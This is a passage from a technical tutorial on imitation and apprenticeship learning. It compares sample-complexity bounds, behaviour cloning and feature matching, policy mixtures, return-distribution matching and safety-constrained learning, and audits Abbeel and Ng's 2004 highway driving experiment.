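If the learner can act in the environment but can't see rewards, it can still learn the dynamics from its own runs. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) collects bounds on how many expert runs and how many of its own runs the learner needs. The table gives three of these bounds, without constants or logarithms, for runs of H steps in which the total reward is at most 1.

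| Environment | Expert runs | Learner's own runs |
|---|---|---|
| S states and A actions, expert never randomises | √H × S/ε | H × S²A/ε² |
| Linear MDP, d features | d/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
| Linear mixture MDP, d features | H × d²/ε² | H²d³/ε² |

A linear MDP requires both the reward and the probability of each next state to be weighted sums of the same d features, with the probability's weights depending on the next state. In a linear mixture MDP, the unknown dynamics are a weighted combination of d known parts. Even if features such as speed and distance to the next car describe the reward well, a designer has no reason to expect them to determine where every car will go.

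For a linear MDP with 64 features, runs of 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the expressions give 6,400 expert runs and about 260 billion learner runs. These are upper bounds without their constants, so they are poor predictions, but they indicate that the learner needs far more runs than the expert. Comparisons of such bounds also need to account for the reward scale. Li and colleagues quote the same linear MDP result elsewhere as H²d/ε² expert runs and H⁴d³/ε² learner runs, because there each step's reward can be as large as 1. With 100 steps, this makes both numbers 10,000 times larger.

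Similar results hold for discounted linear MDPs. For learners that see only the expert's feature values, *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration* proves an upper bound on interaction of d³/((1−γ)⁴·⁵ε²) and a lower bound of d/((1−γ)²ε²). With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, these are about 2.6 trillion and 6,400. It is still unsettled where between these bounds the necessary amount of interaction lies.

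Li and colleagues also give an algorithm that fits a model of the environment to the learner's runs. In each round, it plans with the most favourable model that still explains the data well, which leads the learner to explore. The number of expert runs it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and with the variance of the expert's total reward, but not separately with H. The true reward and the true dynamics must belong to classes the designer supplies.

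### Why knowing the reward may not be enough

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that, for runs of more than one step, a short list of possible rewards is not generally enough for the learner to work out the rest. In their counterexample, the learner fails even though the list contains only the true reward.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and has a fixed number of rounds to interact with the environment. In each round, the learner chooses a policy using everything it has seen so far, runs that policy from a random starting state and observes the states it visits. At each of those states, it may ask the expert for an action. It never observes a reward during these runs, although in the counterexample it already knows the reward function. After the last round, it must output a policy.

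A courier example shows why this isn't enough. There is one busy depot and X rarely used ones, each with two doors. One door leads to the delivery van, which is worth 1, and the other to a dead end, which is worth 0. The learner knows that reaching the van is good but not which door leads there, and finding the right door at one depot doesn't help it find the right door at another. The expert always picks the right door.

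Each rare depot is the starting point with probability 4ε/X. If a depot hasn't come up during training, the learner can only guess and is wrong half the time. Its expected loss after n rounds is therefore at least

2ε × (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ

This is above ε whenever n is less than X/(8ε). With ε = 0.05, the learner needs at least 2,500 rounds for 1,000 rare depots and 2.5 million for a million. Asking the expert doesn't help at depots that haven't come up, and it isn't needed at the others because the learner can find the right door by trying one.

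The reward here is linear in a single feature, "reached the van", so k = 1, yet the number of rounds grows with the number of states. This growth is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which assumes known dynamics. A learner given the reward and a plan of the doors could choose correctly everywhere without an expert. Viano and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't apply when the dynamics are known. The growth is also consistent with the linear MDP bounds, because each door leads to its own destination and a linear MDP would need at least two features per depot to describe that.

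Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, succeeds if the designer has a class of functions containing the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward after each action when the expert takes over from there. This function identifies the right door at each depot. The paper proves that recordings alone aren't sufficient even with such a class, so OVI also needs the expert to label actions in states that the learner visits. The difficulty remains in the depot example, because a class that covers every possible arrangement of doors contains 2ˣ functions, and the logarithm of its size still grows with X.

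### When copying actions is the better choice

Behaviour cloning doesn't use the environment's dynamics because it only predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the common version that chooses the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. Their main condition is that the learner's policy class Π contains the expert's policy. They don't require a linear reward or an optimal expert.

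If the expert never randomises, then with probability at least 1−δ the clone's loss after n runs is at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. This bound weakens the usual objection that copying errors multiply as runs get longer. Earlier analyses allowed the loss to grow with the square of the number of steps. Here it grows at most in proportion to the largest possible total, if the size of the policy class doesn't grow with the length of the run. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs didn't increase the clone's loss relative to the total reward.

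The table compares this bound with the count for feature matching on the 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, using a deterministic expert and δ = 0.05. The feature matching count also assumes a correct linear reward and known dynamics, and the match is measured by the largest gap in any single feature.

| Method | Runs for a 10% error | Runs for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 1,570 | 157,000 |
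| Cloning, any deterministic policy for the grid | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| Cloning, 1,000 candidate policies | 850 | 8,500 |

Feature matching has the better guarantee when the reward has a short description but the expert's behaviour doesn't. Cloning does better when the designer can narrow the possible policies to a short list that includes the expert's. Its advantage grows as the allowed error ε shrinks, because the number of runs it needs grows with 1/ε, while the number feature matching needs grows with 1/ε². In the 2004 gridworld test, the policies available to the one-rule-per-region methods didn't include the expert's.

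Li and colleagues attribute the difference in rates to what each method has to estimate. When the expert is deterministic but the environment is random, a clone only has to learn which action the expert takes, while a learner that matches totals also has to average out the randomness in the expert's runs. They conclude that cloning is preferable for simple, deterministic experts in highly random environments, and that matching is preferable for highly structured rewards.

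If the expert randomises, cloning generally loses its faster rate and also needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². The size of the 1/ε² term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. For the 60/40 courier with equal weights, the choice between roads A and B doesn't affect the reward, so cloning regains the faster rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

Knowing the dynamics doesn't always improve on cloning. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with just two candidate policies in which every learner's expected loss is at least proportional to H/n, even if the learner knows the dynamics and can query the expert. Knowing the dynamics can help when the expert may follow a different rule at every step. Recordings alone then require on the order of H × S/ε runs, compared with √H × S/ε in the table of interaction bounds, or about ten times as many for runs of 100 steps.

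Experimental results also vary with the task and the learner. Li and colleagues gave each method 64 expert runs on three simulated robots and averaged the results over three repetitions.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

The methods that could act in the environment did better on all three robots, and the one that learned a model did by far the best on the humanoid. These methods used neural networks instead of a fixed list of features, so the results support learning from interaction but don't test the linear guarantee.

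Viano and colleagues found that cloning did well on four simpler control tasks with only ten expert runs when its network was as wide as the expert's. As they narrowed the network from 64 units per layer towards 2, making the expert's policy harder to represent, cloning's performance fell. OVI held up better with narrow networks, but it had to query the expert during training.

The available recordings may rule out cloning before any of these bounds matter. Cloning needs the expert's action at every step, in a form the learner can carry out. A video of a person carrying a cup contains no motor commands for a robot arm. Feature matching can still use the video if the designer can measure the features in it and the arm can produce similar feature totals with its own movements.

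## Choosing which of the resulting policies to run

A successful search produces a list of policies, and the designer must then decide what to run. In the courier problem, the max-margin method stopped with "always A", "always B" and "always C" on its list. None of these policies comes close to the 60/40 expert's totals of (6, 4).

The stopping test makes a promise about the list as a whole. If the margin t is at most ε, then for every w of Euclidean length at most 1,

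min over policies j of w·(μE − μⱼ) ≤ ε

so some policy on the list earns at least w·μE − ε. A different w may need a different policy. The right lottery over the list is within ε of the expert for all these weights at once, but no single policy on the list has to be. The table gives each policy's worst case when the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

| Policy | Largest possible loss against the expert | A reward that causes it |
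|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | Only quiet counts |
| Always B | 6 | Only speed counts |
| Always C | 4 | Only speed counts |
| Lottery, A 60% and B 40% | 0 | None |

The designer can ask a person to pick a policy, run the lottery, or convert the lottery into a single randomised policy.

### Letting a person pick

Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies and choose one that performs acceptably, as they did in their driving experiment. With true weights w\* = (0.9, 0.1), a tester who picks "always A" gets 9 and one who picks "always B" gets 1, compared with the expert's 5.8.

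A tester who picks the best policy does at least as well as the lottery. The lottery's value is a weighted average of its policies' values, so at least one of them earns as much as the lottery under the true reward. That policy may also earn much more than the expert, which the lottery can't do.

The tester has to examine at most k + 1 policies, however many rounds the search took, because the designer can shrink any larger lottery without changing its k totals. In a lottery over N policies, a set of N changes, one to each probability, preserves the totals and the sum of the probabilities if it satisfies k + 1 linear equations. When N is larger than k + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero set of changes satisfies them all. The designer scales up those changes until one probability reaches zero, drops that policy, and repeats until at most k + 1 policies remain. This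 is Carathéodory's theorem, which Abbeel and Ng cite.

For example, suppose the courier's learner also has a policy that splits trips evenly between A and B, with totals of (5, 5). A lottery that gives each of the four policies a 25% chance has totals of (4.25, 4.25). Dividing the even-split policy's 25% equally between "always A" and "always B" leaves both totals unchanged and reduces the lottery to three policies.

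The shortened lottery is still within ε of the expert, so at least one of its policies has a value no lower than the expert's minus ε. With 64 features, the tester examines at most 65 policies. If the expert's totals lie on or outside the edge of what the list can produce, k policies are enough. In the courier example, only A and B are needed.

The list is guaranteed to contain a good policy, but the tester has to find it. If the tester's estimate of each policy's value can be off by up to g, the chosen policy may be worse than the expert by up to ε + 2g. Rare failures are the hardest to judge. A policy that causes an accident in 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of completing 50 trial runs without one.

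A designer with no tester might draw one policy from the lottery and keep it. Before the draw, the expected value is the expert's 5.8, but afterwards either every run earns 9 or every run earns 1. To get the expert's average across runs, the designer has to draw again at the start of each run.

### Converting the lottery into one policy

Syed and colleagues showed how to turn any lottery into a single policy with the same value. If the lottery picks policy j with probability λⱼ, and that policy's occupancy measure is xⱼ, the new policy takes action a in state s with probability

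π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a) / Σ over a′ of Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a′)

The numerator is the lottery's average discounted number of visits to s in which it takes action a. The denominator is its average discounted number of visits to s.

The proof uses the flow equations from the linear program. Each policy's occupancy measure satisfies these linear equations, so the averaged measure does too. For given action probabilities, the equations have only one solution because γ is below 1, so the averaged measure must be the occupancy measure of the new policy. Zahavy and colleagues add to the theorem that feature totals also carry over to the new policy, since they depend only on the occupancy measure.

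For the courier, averaging the occupancy measures (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 gives (6, 4, 0). The new policy takes road A 60% of the time and road B 40%, as the expert does.

Averaging the action probabilities gives the same answer when there is only one state, but it can be badly wrong when there are more. Suppose the courier starts every run in the old town and can cross a bridge to the new town but can't come back. One policy never crosses, another crosses at the first step, and the lottery chooses each with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the policies spend 10 and 1 discounted steps in the old town, an average of 5.5. The lottery averages 0.5 crossings, so the formula gives a crossing probability of 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, at each step. Following this rule also gives 5.5 discounted steps in the old town. Averaging the action probabilities would give a crossing probability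 of 1/2 and only 1.8 discounted steps there.

Syed and colleagues prefer a single policy because it is simpler to describe and its behaviour is more natural. The conversion requires the occupancy measure of each policy in the lottery, which the designer has after solving for that policy with a linear program. A designer who has only a simulator can run the lottery many times and record how often it takes each action in each state, weighting step t by γᵗ. This works if there are few enough states that the runs visit each relevant one repeatedly.

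### Equal averages with unequal spread

The conversion preserves averages, but individual runs can look very different. If only speed counts, the lottery over A and B earns 10 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its average is 6 and its standard deviation is 4.90. The converted policy, which chooses afresh at every step, also averages 6, but its standard deviation is only

√(0.6 × 0.4 / (1 − γ²)) = 1.12

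The ratio between the two is √((1+γ)/(1−γ)), which is about 4.4 here and 14 when γ is 0.99.

The converted policy matches the courier's spread because the courier also makes a new choice at each step. An expert who picked a road each morning and kept to it all day would have the same spread as the lottery, and the converted policy would vary less than that expert.

The designer can compare spreads without knowing the weights. For a linear reward with fixed weights,

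variance of reward = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ × (covariance of totals i and j)

where i and j run over the features. The courier's variance is 24(w₁ − w₂)² under the lottery and 1.26(w₁ − w₂)² under the converted policy. If a policy's covariances equal the expert's, its variance equals the expert's under every linear reward. The recordings already contain the totals for this comparison, though estimates of covariances need more runs than estimates of averages.

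### Matching the whole distribution

Two policies with the same average and variance can still have very different worst runs. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* proposes matching the whole distribution and measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount totals have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When only speed counts, the courier's lottery has the same average as the expert but is about 3.9 away by this measure.

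If the Wasserstein distance between two policies' return distributions is at most ε, their average returns differ by at most ε, and their averages over the worst fraction α of runs differ by at most ε/α. If each of the H steps earns between 0 and 1, their variances differ by at most 4Hε. These bounds can be loose. For the worst 10% of runs, a distance of 0.5 allows the averages to differ by as much as 5.

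Some experts have a distribution that no policy can match if it depends only on the current state. In the paper's example, a run first earns 1 or 0 by chance, and the expert then chooses between another 1 and 0. The expert takes the second 1 only after missing the first, so every run earns exactly 1. If the learner's final choice ignores what happened earlier, only half its runs earn exactly 1, and its distance from the expert is 0.5 even when the averages match. Choosing randomly among such learners doesn't help, because the policy is chosen before the chance outcome is known.

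The solution is to let the policy also depend on the reward collected so far. There is always such a policy that matches the expert's distribution exactly. Since the collected reward can take an enormous number of values, the paper rounds each step's reward to a multiple of θ, which adds at most Hθ to the distance.

The paper has two algorithms, both of which assume that the designer knows the reward. RS-BC copies how often the expert takes each action for each combination of state, step and rounded reward so far. RS-KT needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the distribution of the expert's totals and uses a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest. The number of runs it needs is

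2H²/ε² × ln(2/δ)

or about 740 for an error of 10% of the largest possible total and δ = 0.05, however many states there are. The computation is much more expensive, because the linear program needs a variable for every state, action, step and rounded total. For the 128 by 128 grid and runs of 460 steps, that is about a trillion variables.

The paper tested both on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance to the expert. MIMIC-MD is a standard imitation method for known transitions.

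| Method | Expert uses history, 20 runs | Expert uses history, 10,000 runs | Expert ignores history, 20 runs | Expert ignores history, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

When the expert used the history of the run, the two standard methods barely improved with more data beyond a certain point. When the expert ignored the history, plain cloning did best, and it did not require knowledge of the reward. So before taking on the extra work, a designer should check whether the expert acts differently in the same state depending on whether the run started well or badly.

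If the reward is unknown but the transitions are known, on the order of SAH³/ε² runs, ignoring logarithms, are enough to match the expert's distribution under every possible reward. The paper doesn't give an efficient way to compute the matching policy. If the designer has a list of d candidate rewards, the number of runs RS-KT needs grows only with ln d, but the policy has to keep a running total for each candidate, and the number of combinations of totals grows exponentially with d.

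The paper also extends both algorithms to rewards that are linear in known features. If the weights stay fixed during a run, a policy can track running totals of the features instead of the candidate rewards. Matching the joint distribution of the k feature totals then matches the distribution of total reward for every weight vector w. Matching each feature's distribution separately isn't enough. Suppose two features each total 10 in half the runs and 0 in the other half. With weights (0.5, 0.5), a run earns either 10 or 0 if the features total 10 in the same runs, but always 5 if they total 10 in different runs.

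Such a policy needs a lot of memory. With 100 steps and features rounded to multiples of 0.1, each feature has about 1,000 possible running totals. Two features give a million combinations, and 15 features give 10⁴⁵. For problems with more than a few features, comparing covariances is the more realistic check.

### Putting a limit on the probability of harm

Some users need a limit on the probability that a run contains any harm. Matching the total for "collision" doesn't provide one. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of picking a policy that collides at every step and a 90% chance of picking one that never collides. One run in ten contains a collision. If there is only one state, as in the courier example, the converted policy collides with probability 10% at each step, which gives the same discounted total of 1, but 88% of its runs contain a collision within 20 steps.

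The lottery's probability of harm is the average of its members' probabilities, so if every member is below the limit, the lottery is too. A designer who converts the lottery has to check the result against the limit again.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) builds such a limit into the search. The designer marks certain states as unsafe and sets the highest acceptable probability of entering one within a given number of steps. A program called a model checker calculates this probability for each new policy from the transition probabilities. If the policy is within the limit, the method adds it to the list of candidates. If not, the model checker produces a set of unsafe paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit, and the method calculates the feature totals of those paths.

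The method then chooses the next candidate weights to separate the expert from the policies on the list, and to separate those policies from the unsafe paths. It puts more emphasis on avoiding the unsafe paths after a failure and returns to imitating the expert after a success. It stops when it finds a safe policy within ε of the expert. If it can make no further progress before then, it stops and returns the closest safe policy found.

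The method needs a safe policy to start from, such as one that never leaves the starting cell. The theorem guarantees that the final policy stays within the limit and that its feature totals are no further from the expert's than the starting policy's are. It doesn't guarantee near-expert performance, and there may be no policy that is both safe enough and close enough to the expert.

Zhou and Li motivate the method with an 8 by 8 grid. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations enters one. The ordinary method learned a policy that enters an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%. With that probability limited to 20% and then 5%, the new method found policies at 19.0% and 4.2%.

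The 82.6% doesn't contradict Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. An expert with a 24.6% risk would enter an unsafe cell in about 2,460 of 10,000 ordinary runs, so these demonstrations can't be a representative sample, and their average doesn't estimate the expert's true totals. Zhou and Li also describe the ordinary method as returning the last policy it finds, which may not match the expert on its own. No feature directly recorded whether the agent was in an unsafe cell.

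In a second test, the learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. A run was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was too far to the same side.

| Policy | Probability of harm in the model | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
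| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The policy found under the 10% limit also satisfies the 20% and 30% limits, yet it balanced the pole for longer than the policies found under those limits. The search therefore doesn't reliably find the best safe policy, so it makes sense to try several limits stricter than the required one. Every candidate policy is safe, so the designer can also look for a randomized choice among them that matches the expert more closely than any single policy does.

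Tight limits can make the task impossible. In a third test, a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill without speeding near either edge. The ordinary method took 54 steps on average and had a 69.2% probability of breaking the speed rule. When that probability was limited to 20%, the car never reached the top in the 66 steps allowed.

The harm probabilities for the cart and the car come from models that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the limits hold only in those models. If a model's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.1% at each step, the true chance of harm over 200 steps can be 18 percentage points higher than the calculated one.

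A designer with explicit transition probabilities can instead add the limit to Syed and colleagues' linear program. The state needs a marker that records whether harm has already occurred, so that the program counts only the first harm in each run. If h is the expected discounted total of that count, the probability of harm within t steps is at most h/γᵗ, so the constraint h ≤ p\*γᵗ keeps that probability at or below a limit p\*. For a 5% limit over 64 steps with γ = 0.99, h must be at most 0.026. The constraint also rules out some policies that meet the limit, but if the designer lists each feature together with its negative, the program still finds the closest match among the policies that remain.

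## Auditing a claimed guarantee, with the 2004 driving experiment as the example

A claim of near-expert performance is often a single sentence. Gammelli and colleagues, for instance, promise performance "comparable to that of the expert" once the feature expectations match within a small tolerance. Anyone relying on such a claim needs the numbers behind it. The questions below are in the order that saves the most work, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

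1. How large a loss does the claim allow, and under which rewards? It should state ε, the discount factor, the limit on the weights and whether the totals have been multiplied by 1−γ.
2. Does the feature list cover what the user cares about? Ask for the full list, and for the expert's comparisons of situations that have identical features. If the claim includes a bound on the representation error, ask where it comes from.
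3. Is the expert good enough by the user's standard? A close match can't answer this. Accident records, test scores or the expert's own feature totals can.
4. How accurately do the recordings measure the expert's totals? The evidence is the number of independent runs, their length and how much each feature's total varies between them.
5. How close did the learner come? Ask for the gap on every feature, measured on fresh runs, and for the final value of the stopping test.
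6. Does the match hold where the learner will work? Real runs there are the best evidence, and a limit on the model's error is the next best.
7. Is the policy that will run the same one that someone measured? A lottery can match the expert when none of its members does.
8. Is a good average enough? If not, ask for the spread of the totals and the probability of harm. For some uses, only the whole distribution will do, which is the subject of *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*.

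### Adding up the errors

Several errors can each look harmless and still use up the whole tolerance together. Theorem 2 of Syed and Schapire combines them in one formula:

ε′ = (ε − 2εF − εP − 2εH − 2η/(1−γ)) / 3

Here ε is the total loss the user accepts, εF the error in the computed totals of each learner policy, εP the planner's error, εH the error from ending the recordings early, and η the representation error per step. The remainder, ε′, determines how many expert runs the theorem requires:

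m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Suppose γ = 0.99, so the largest possible total is 100, and the user accepts a loss of 10. The planner's error is 1, and the errors from truncation and from estimating the learner's totals are 0.5 each. These three use up 3 of the 10. A representation error of 0.01 per step uses up another 2, leaving 5, a third of which is 1.67. With 15 features and δ = 0.05, the theorem then requires about 46,000 runs.

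| Representation error per step | Left of the 10 | ε′ | Expert runs | Rounds of MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.33 | 23,500 | 22,400 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.67 | 46,100 | 43,900 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 1.00 | 128,000 | 122,000 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.33 | 1,150,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 0.035 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

These counts assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. If the designer doesn't know, the list grows from 15 features to 31, and the second row requires about 51,000 runs.

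The representation error deserves the most attention because the formula multiplies it by 200. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.005 reduces the number of runs from 46,000 to 32,000, the same reduction as replacing the planner with a perfect one.

A designer uses this formula to plan a project. An auditor who arrives after the training can often use a simpler sum, because the learner's policy already exists and its totals can be measured. If the best-fitting weights are within the 1-norm limit, then

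loss ≤ largest measured gap + error in the expert's totals + error in the learner's totals + εH + 2η/(1−γ)

The truncation error counts once here, provided both sets of runs stop at the same step. Suppose the largest measured gap is 3, the expert's totals are accurate to within 2 and the learner's to within 0.5, and the other errors are as before. The loss is then at most 3 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 8, which is acceptable. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 8,000 expert runs are enough to measure 15 totals to within 2 with 95% confidence. The planner's error and the number of rounds no longer matter, because the measured gap already includes their effects.

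### What Abbeel and Ng did in the driving simulator

The best-known demonstration of feature matching is the second experiment in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper. It simulates a three-lane highway on which the learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. Three of the car's five actions steer it smoothly into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or right, where it drives parallel to the highway. Because the car can't slow down, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision.

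One of the researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles:

- "nice" avoids collisions above all, and prefers the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road;
- "nasty" hits as many cars as possible;
- "right lane nice" keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid hitting cars there;
- "right lane nasty" drives off the road on the right but returns to hit cars in the right lane;
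- "middle lane" stays in the middle and ignores all other cars, so it crashes into the ones in its way.

The simulator ran at ten steps per second, so each demonstration had 1,200 samples. Five of the 15 features recorded which lane the car was in, counting the two off-road strips as lanes. The other ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 meant a collision.

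Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm for 30 rounds on each driving style, using a planner that solved a discretised version of the problem, and then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. They report that the algorithm was "qualitatively able to mimic" every style, and they published videos of the demonstrations and the learned policies. They couldn't report how much reward the learner earned because nobody had specified a true reward.

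Abbeel and Ng published six of the 15 feature expectations. The table gives them as percentages of driving time, with the demonstrator's first and the learner's second.

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0.01 | 0 / 0.04 | 13.25 / 9.04 | 20.33 / 22.87 | 59.83 / 60.41 | 6.58 / 7.64 |
| Nasty | 11.67 / 13.32 | 0 / 0 | 6.33 / 10.45 | 46.67 / 31.96 | 47.00 / 57.59 | 0 / 0 |
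| Right lane nice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.33 / 0 | 70.58 / 74.47 | 29.08 / 25.54 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.00 / 5.69 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.33 / 0 | 29.08 / 26.66 | 70.58 / 73.34 |
| Middle lane | 6.00 / 5.42 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Abbeel and Ng give no discount factor for this experiment. In every style, the demonstrator's lane figures add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and each corresponds to a whole number of the 1,200 samples, so they look like per-step averages rather than discounted totals. The guarantee has the same form for average reward per step, so the gaps can still be converted into losses.

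### What the published gaps allow

If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the largest possible loss is the largest gap on any one feature.

| Style | Largest published gap, per step | A reward that causes this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.042 | +1 for being in the left lane |
| Nasty | 0.147 | +1 for being in the middle lane |
| Right lane nice | 0.039 | −1 for being in the right lane |
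| Right lane nasty | 0.028 | −1 for being off the road on the right |
| Middle lane | 0.006 | +1 for colliding |

Judged only on the published features, the nasty learner misses the earlier example's 10% target and the other four learners meet it. But most of these worst-case rewards bear little relation to the driving styles. The nasty driver's stated aim was to hit cars, and the learner spent more time in collisions than the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator's true reward was +1 for colliding, the learner earned 0.0165 more per step than the demonstrator, and the gap of 0.147 in the middle lane had no effect on reward.

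A small gap can also be misleading. The nice learner was in a collision about 0.01% of the time, or roughly a tenth of a second in every 17 minutes. That is much smaller than the lane gap of 0.042, but many users would care about it far more. A tolerance of 0.042 applied to collisions would allow five seconds of contact in every two minutes.

The gaps in the table are only lower bounds on the largest gap over all 15 features. The nine unpublished features are the nonzero distances to the nearest car, so they contain all the list's information about following too closely. If the nice demonstrator usually stayed five car lengths from the nearest car and the learner usually stayed one, the published columns could be unchanged while the worst-case loss could be close to 1 per step.

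The demonstrator's figures are estimates from one short drive. The nasty driver spent about 47% of the time in each of two lanes. If the driver changed between them every five seconds on average, two minutes would contain about 24 changes, and the standard error of each share would be about 10 percentage points, compared with only 1.4 points for 1,200 independent samples. The gap of 14.7 points could therefore be largely due to chance. A learner that reproduced the recorded shares exactly could still be 10 or 20 points away from the driver's usual habits.

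The "right lane nice" driver spent 847 samples in the right lane, 349 off the road and 4 in the middle lane. The "right lane nasty" driver has the same counts with the right-lane and off-road numbers swapped. Abbeel and Ng don't comment on this. The same traffic in both recordings could explain much of it, since the nice driver leaves the road when a car blocks the lane and the nasty driver returns to hit that car. But an exact swap is still surprising in two drives done by hand, and an auditor would ask for the original recordings.

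Abbeel and Ng also published the weights that produced each policy. They say the weights generally make intuitive sense. The weights for the nice policy, for example, include −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right lane.

The middle-lane policy shows why these weights are not preferences. The driver never used the left or right lane, so the demonstration contains no information about which is worse. Yet the weights are 0.81 on the middle lane, −0.28 on the left and −0.51 on the right. In all five styles, the lane weights add up to zero apart from rounding. The algorithm should produce this result, because each candidate set of weights is a scaled difference between two sets of totals whose lane shares have the same sum. The right lane's weight is probably more negative only because the earlier policies spent more time there.

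### Which conditions the experiment met

| Question | Evidence from the driving experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | No ε, discount factor or true reward | No numerical claim to test |
| Feature list | Lanes and distances suit the described styles | Plausible, with a gap |
| Expert | Able to drive in each style, but three styles crash | Depends on the user |
| Recordings | One two-minute run per style | Not met |
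| Closeness of the match | Six of 15 features, no stopping value | Not shown |
| Environment | Same simulator for driver and learner | Met, with an approximate planner |
| Policy | Published totals belong to the chosen policy | Met |
| Spread between runs | Videos only | Not shown |

The 15 features suit the descriptions well, because a driver who avoids collisions and prefers some lanes to others has a reward close to a weighted sum of them. But Abbeel and Ng's list of what people care about in driving includes not changing lanes too often, and none of the features counts lane changes. A learner could swerve back and forth every second and still match the expert's share of time in each lane, so the swerving would show up in the videos but not in the feature totals.

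The single recording is the clearest failure. Brown and Niekum turned Syed and Schapire's theorem around to calculate what loss a given number of runs can rule out:

ε ≤ 3/(1−γ) × √(2/m × ln(2k/δ))

For one run, 15 features and δ = 0.05, the bound is almost 11 times the largest possible total, whatever the discount factor. The bound falls below that total only at 116 runs, and even then it rules out almost nothing.

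The stopping test might have provided some evidence about the match, but Abbeel and Ng ran a fixed 30 rounds and didn't publish the final distance. They did publish the totals for the policy they chose, so a reader can see how it behaves on the six features.

Choosing a policy by inspection also makes its resemblance to the demonstrator weaker evidence for the method. If someone looks through about 30 policies for one that drives like the demonstrator, the chosen policy will probably look more like the demonstrator than a typical one does. This isn't a problem for a user who just wants one good policy. A stronger test of the method would have been to show the videos to people who hadn't chosen the policies and ask them to match each learner to its demonstrator.

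In the experiment, the algorithm found recognisable versions of five driving styles, using two minutes of driving for each and a short list of features. The experiment does not show that any learner satisfied the theorem's bound, and Abbeel and Ng did not claim that it did.

### What later tests measured

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a highway test that supplies some of the missing numbers. They had the expert's policy, so they could measure how far the learner's feature expectations were from the expert's and what share of actions the learner predicted wrongly. They tested a "lawful" expert and an "outlaw" expert, and gave the learners many irrelevant features.

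| Driver | Distance, lawful | Average speed, lawful | Distance, outlaw | Average speed, outlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 2.41 | 0 | 2.38 |
| Levine and colleagues' method | 0.025 | 2.31 | 0.027 | 2.38 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 0.202 | 1.05 | 0.164 | 1.06 |
| Random | 0.220 | 1.05 | 0.184 | 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's method ended only about 10% closer to the experts than random driving did, and it drove at less than half their speed. It also mispredicted 39% of the expert's actions in both cases, compared with 41% to 43% for random driving. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee for a learner that fails to match the expert's feature expectations. But it shows why an auditor should ask for the measured distance even when the method has a proof and has worked on a similar task.

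The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and gives one result per method. A single policy from Abbeel and Ng's list can be far from the expert even when the right random mixture of those policies would match the expert. A linear reward also may not fit the experts' habits. Levine and colleagues count speeding in the right lane as a violation for the lawful driver and speeding near police cars as a violation for the outlaw, and both rules depend on combinations of features.

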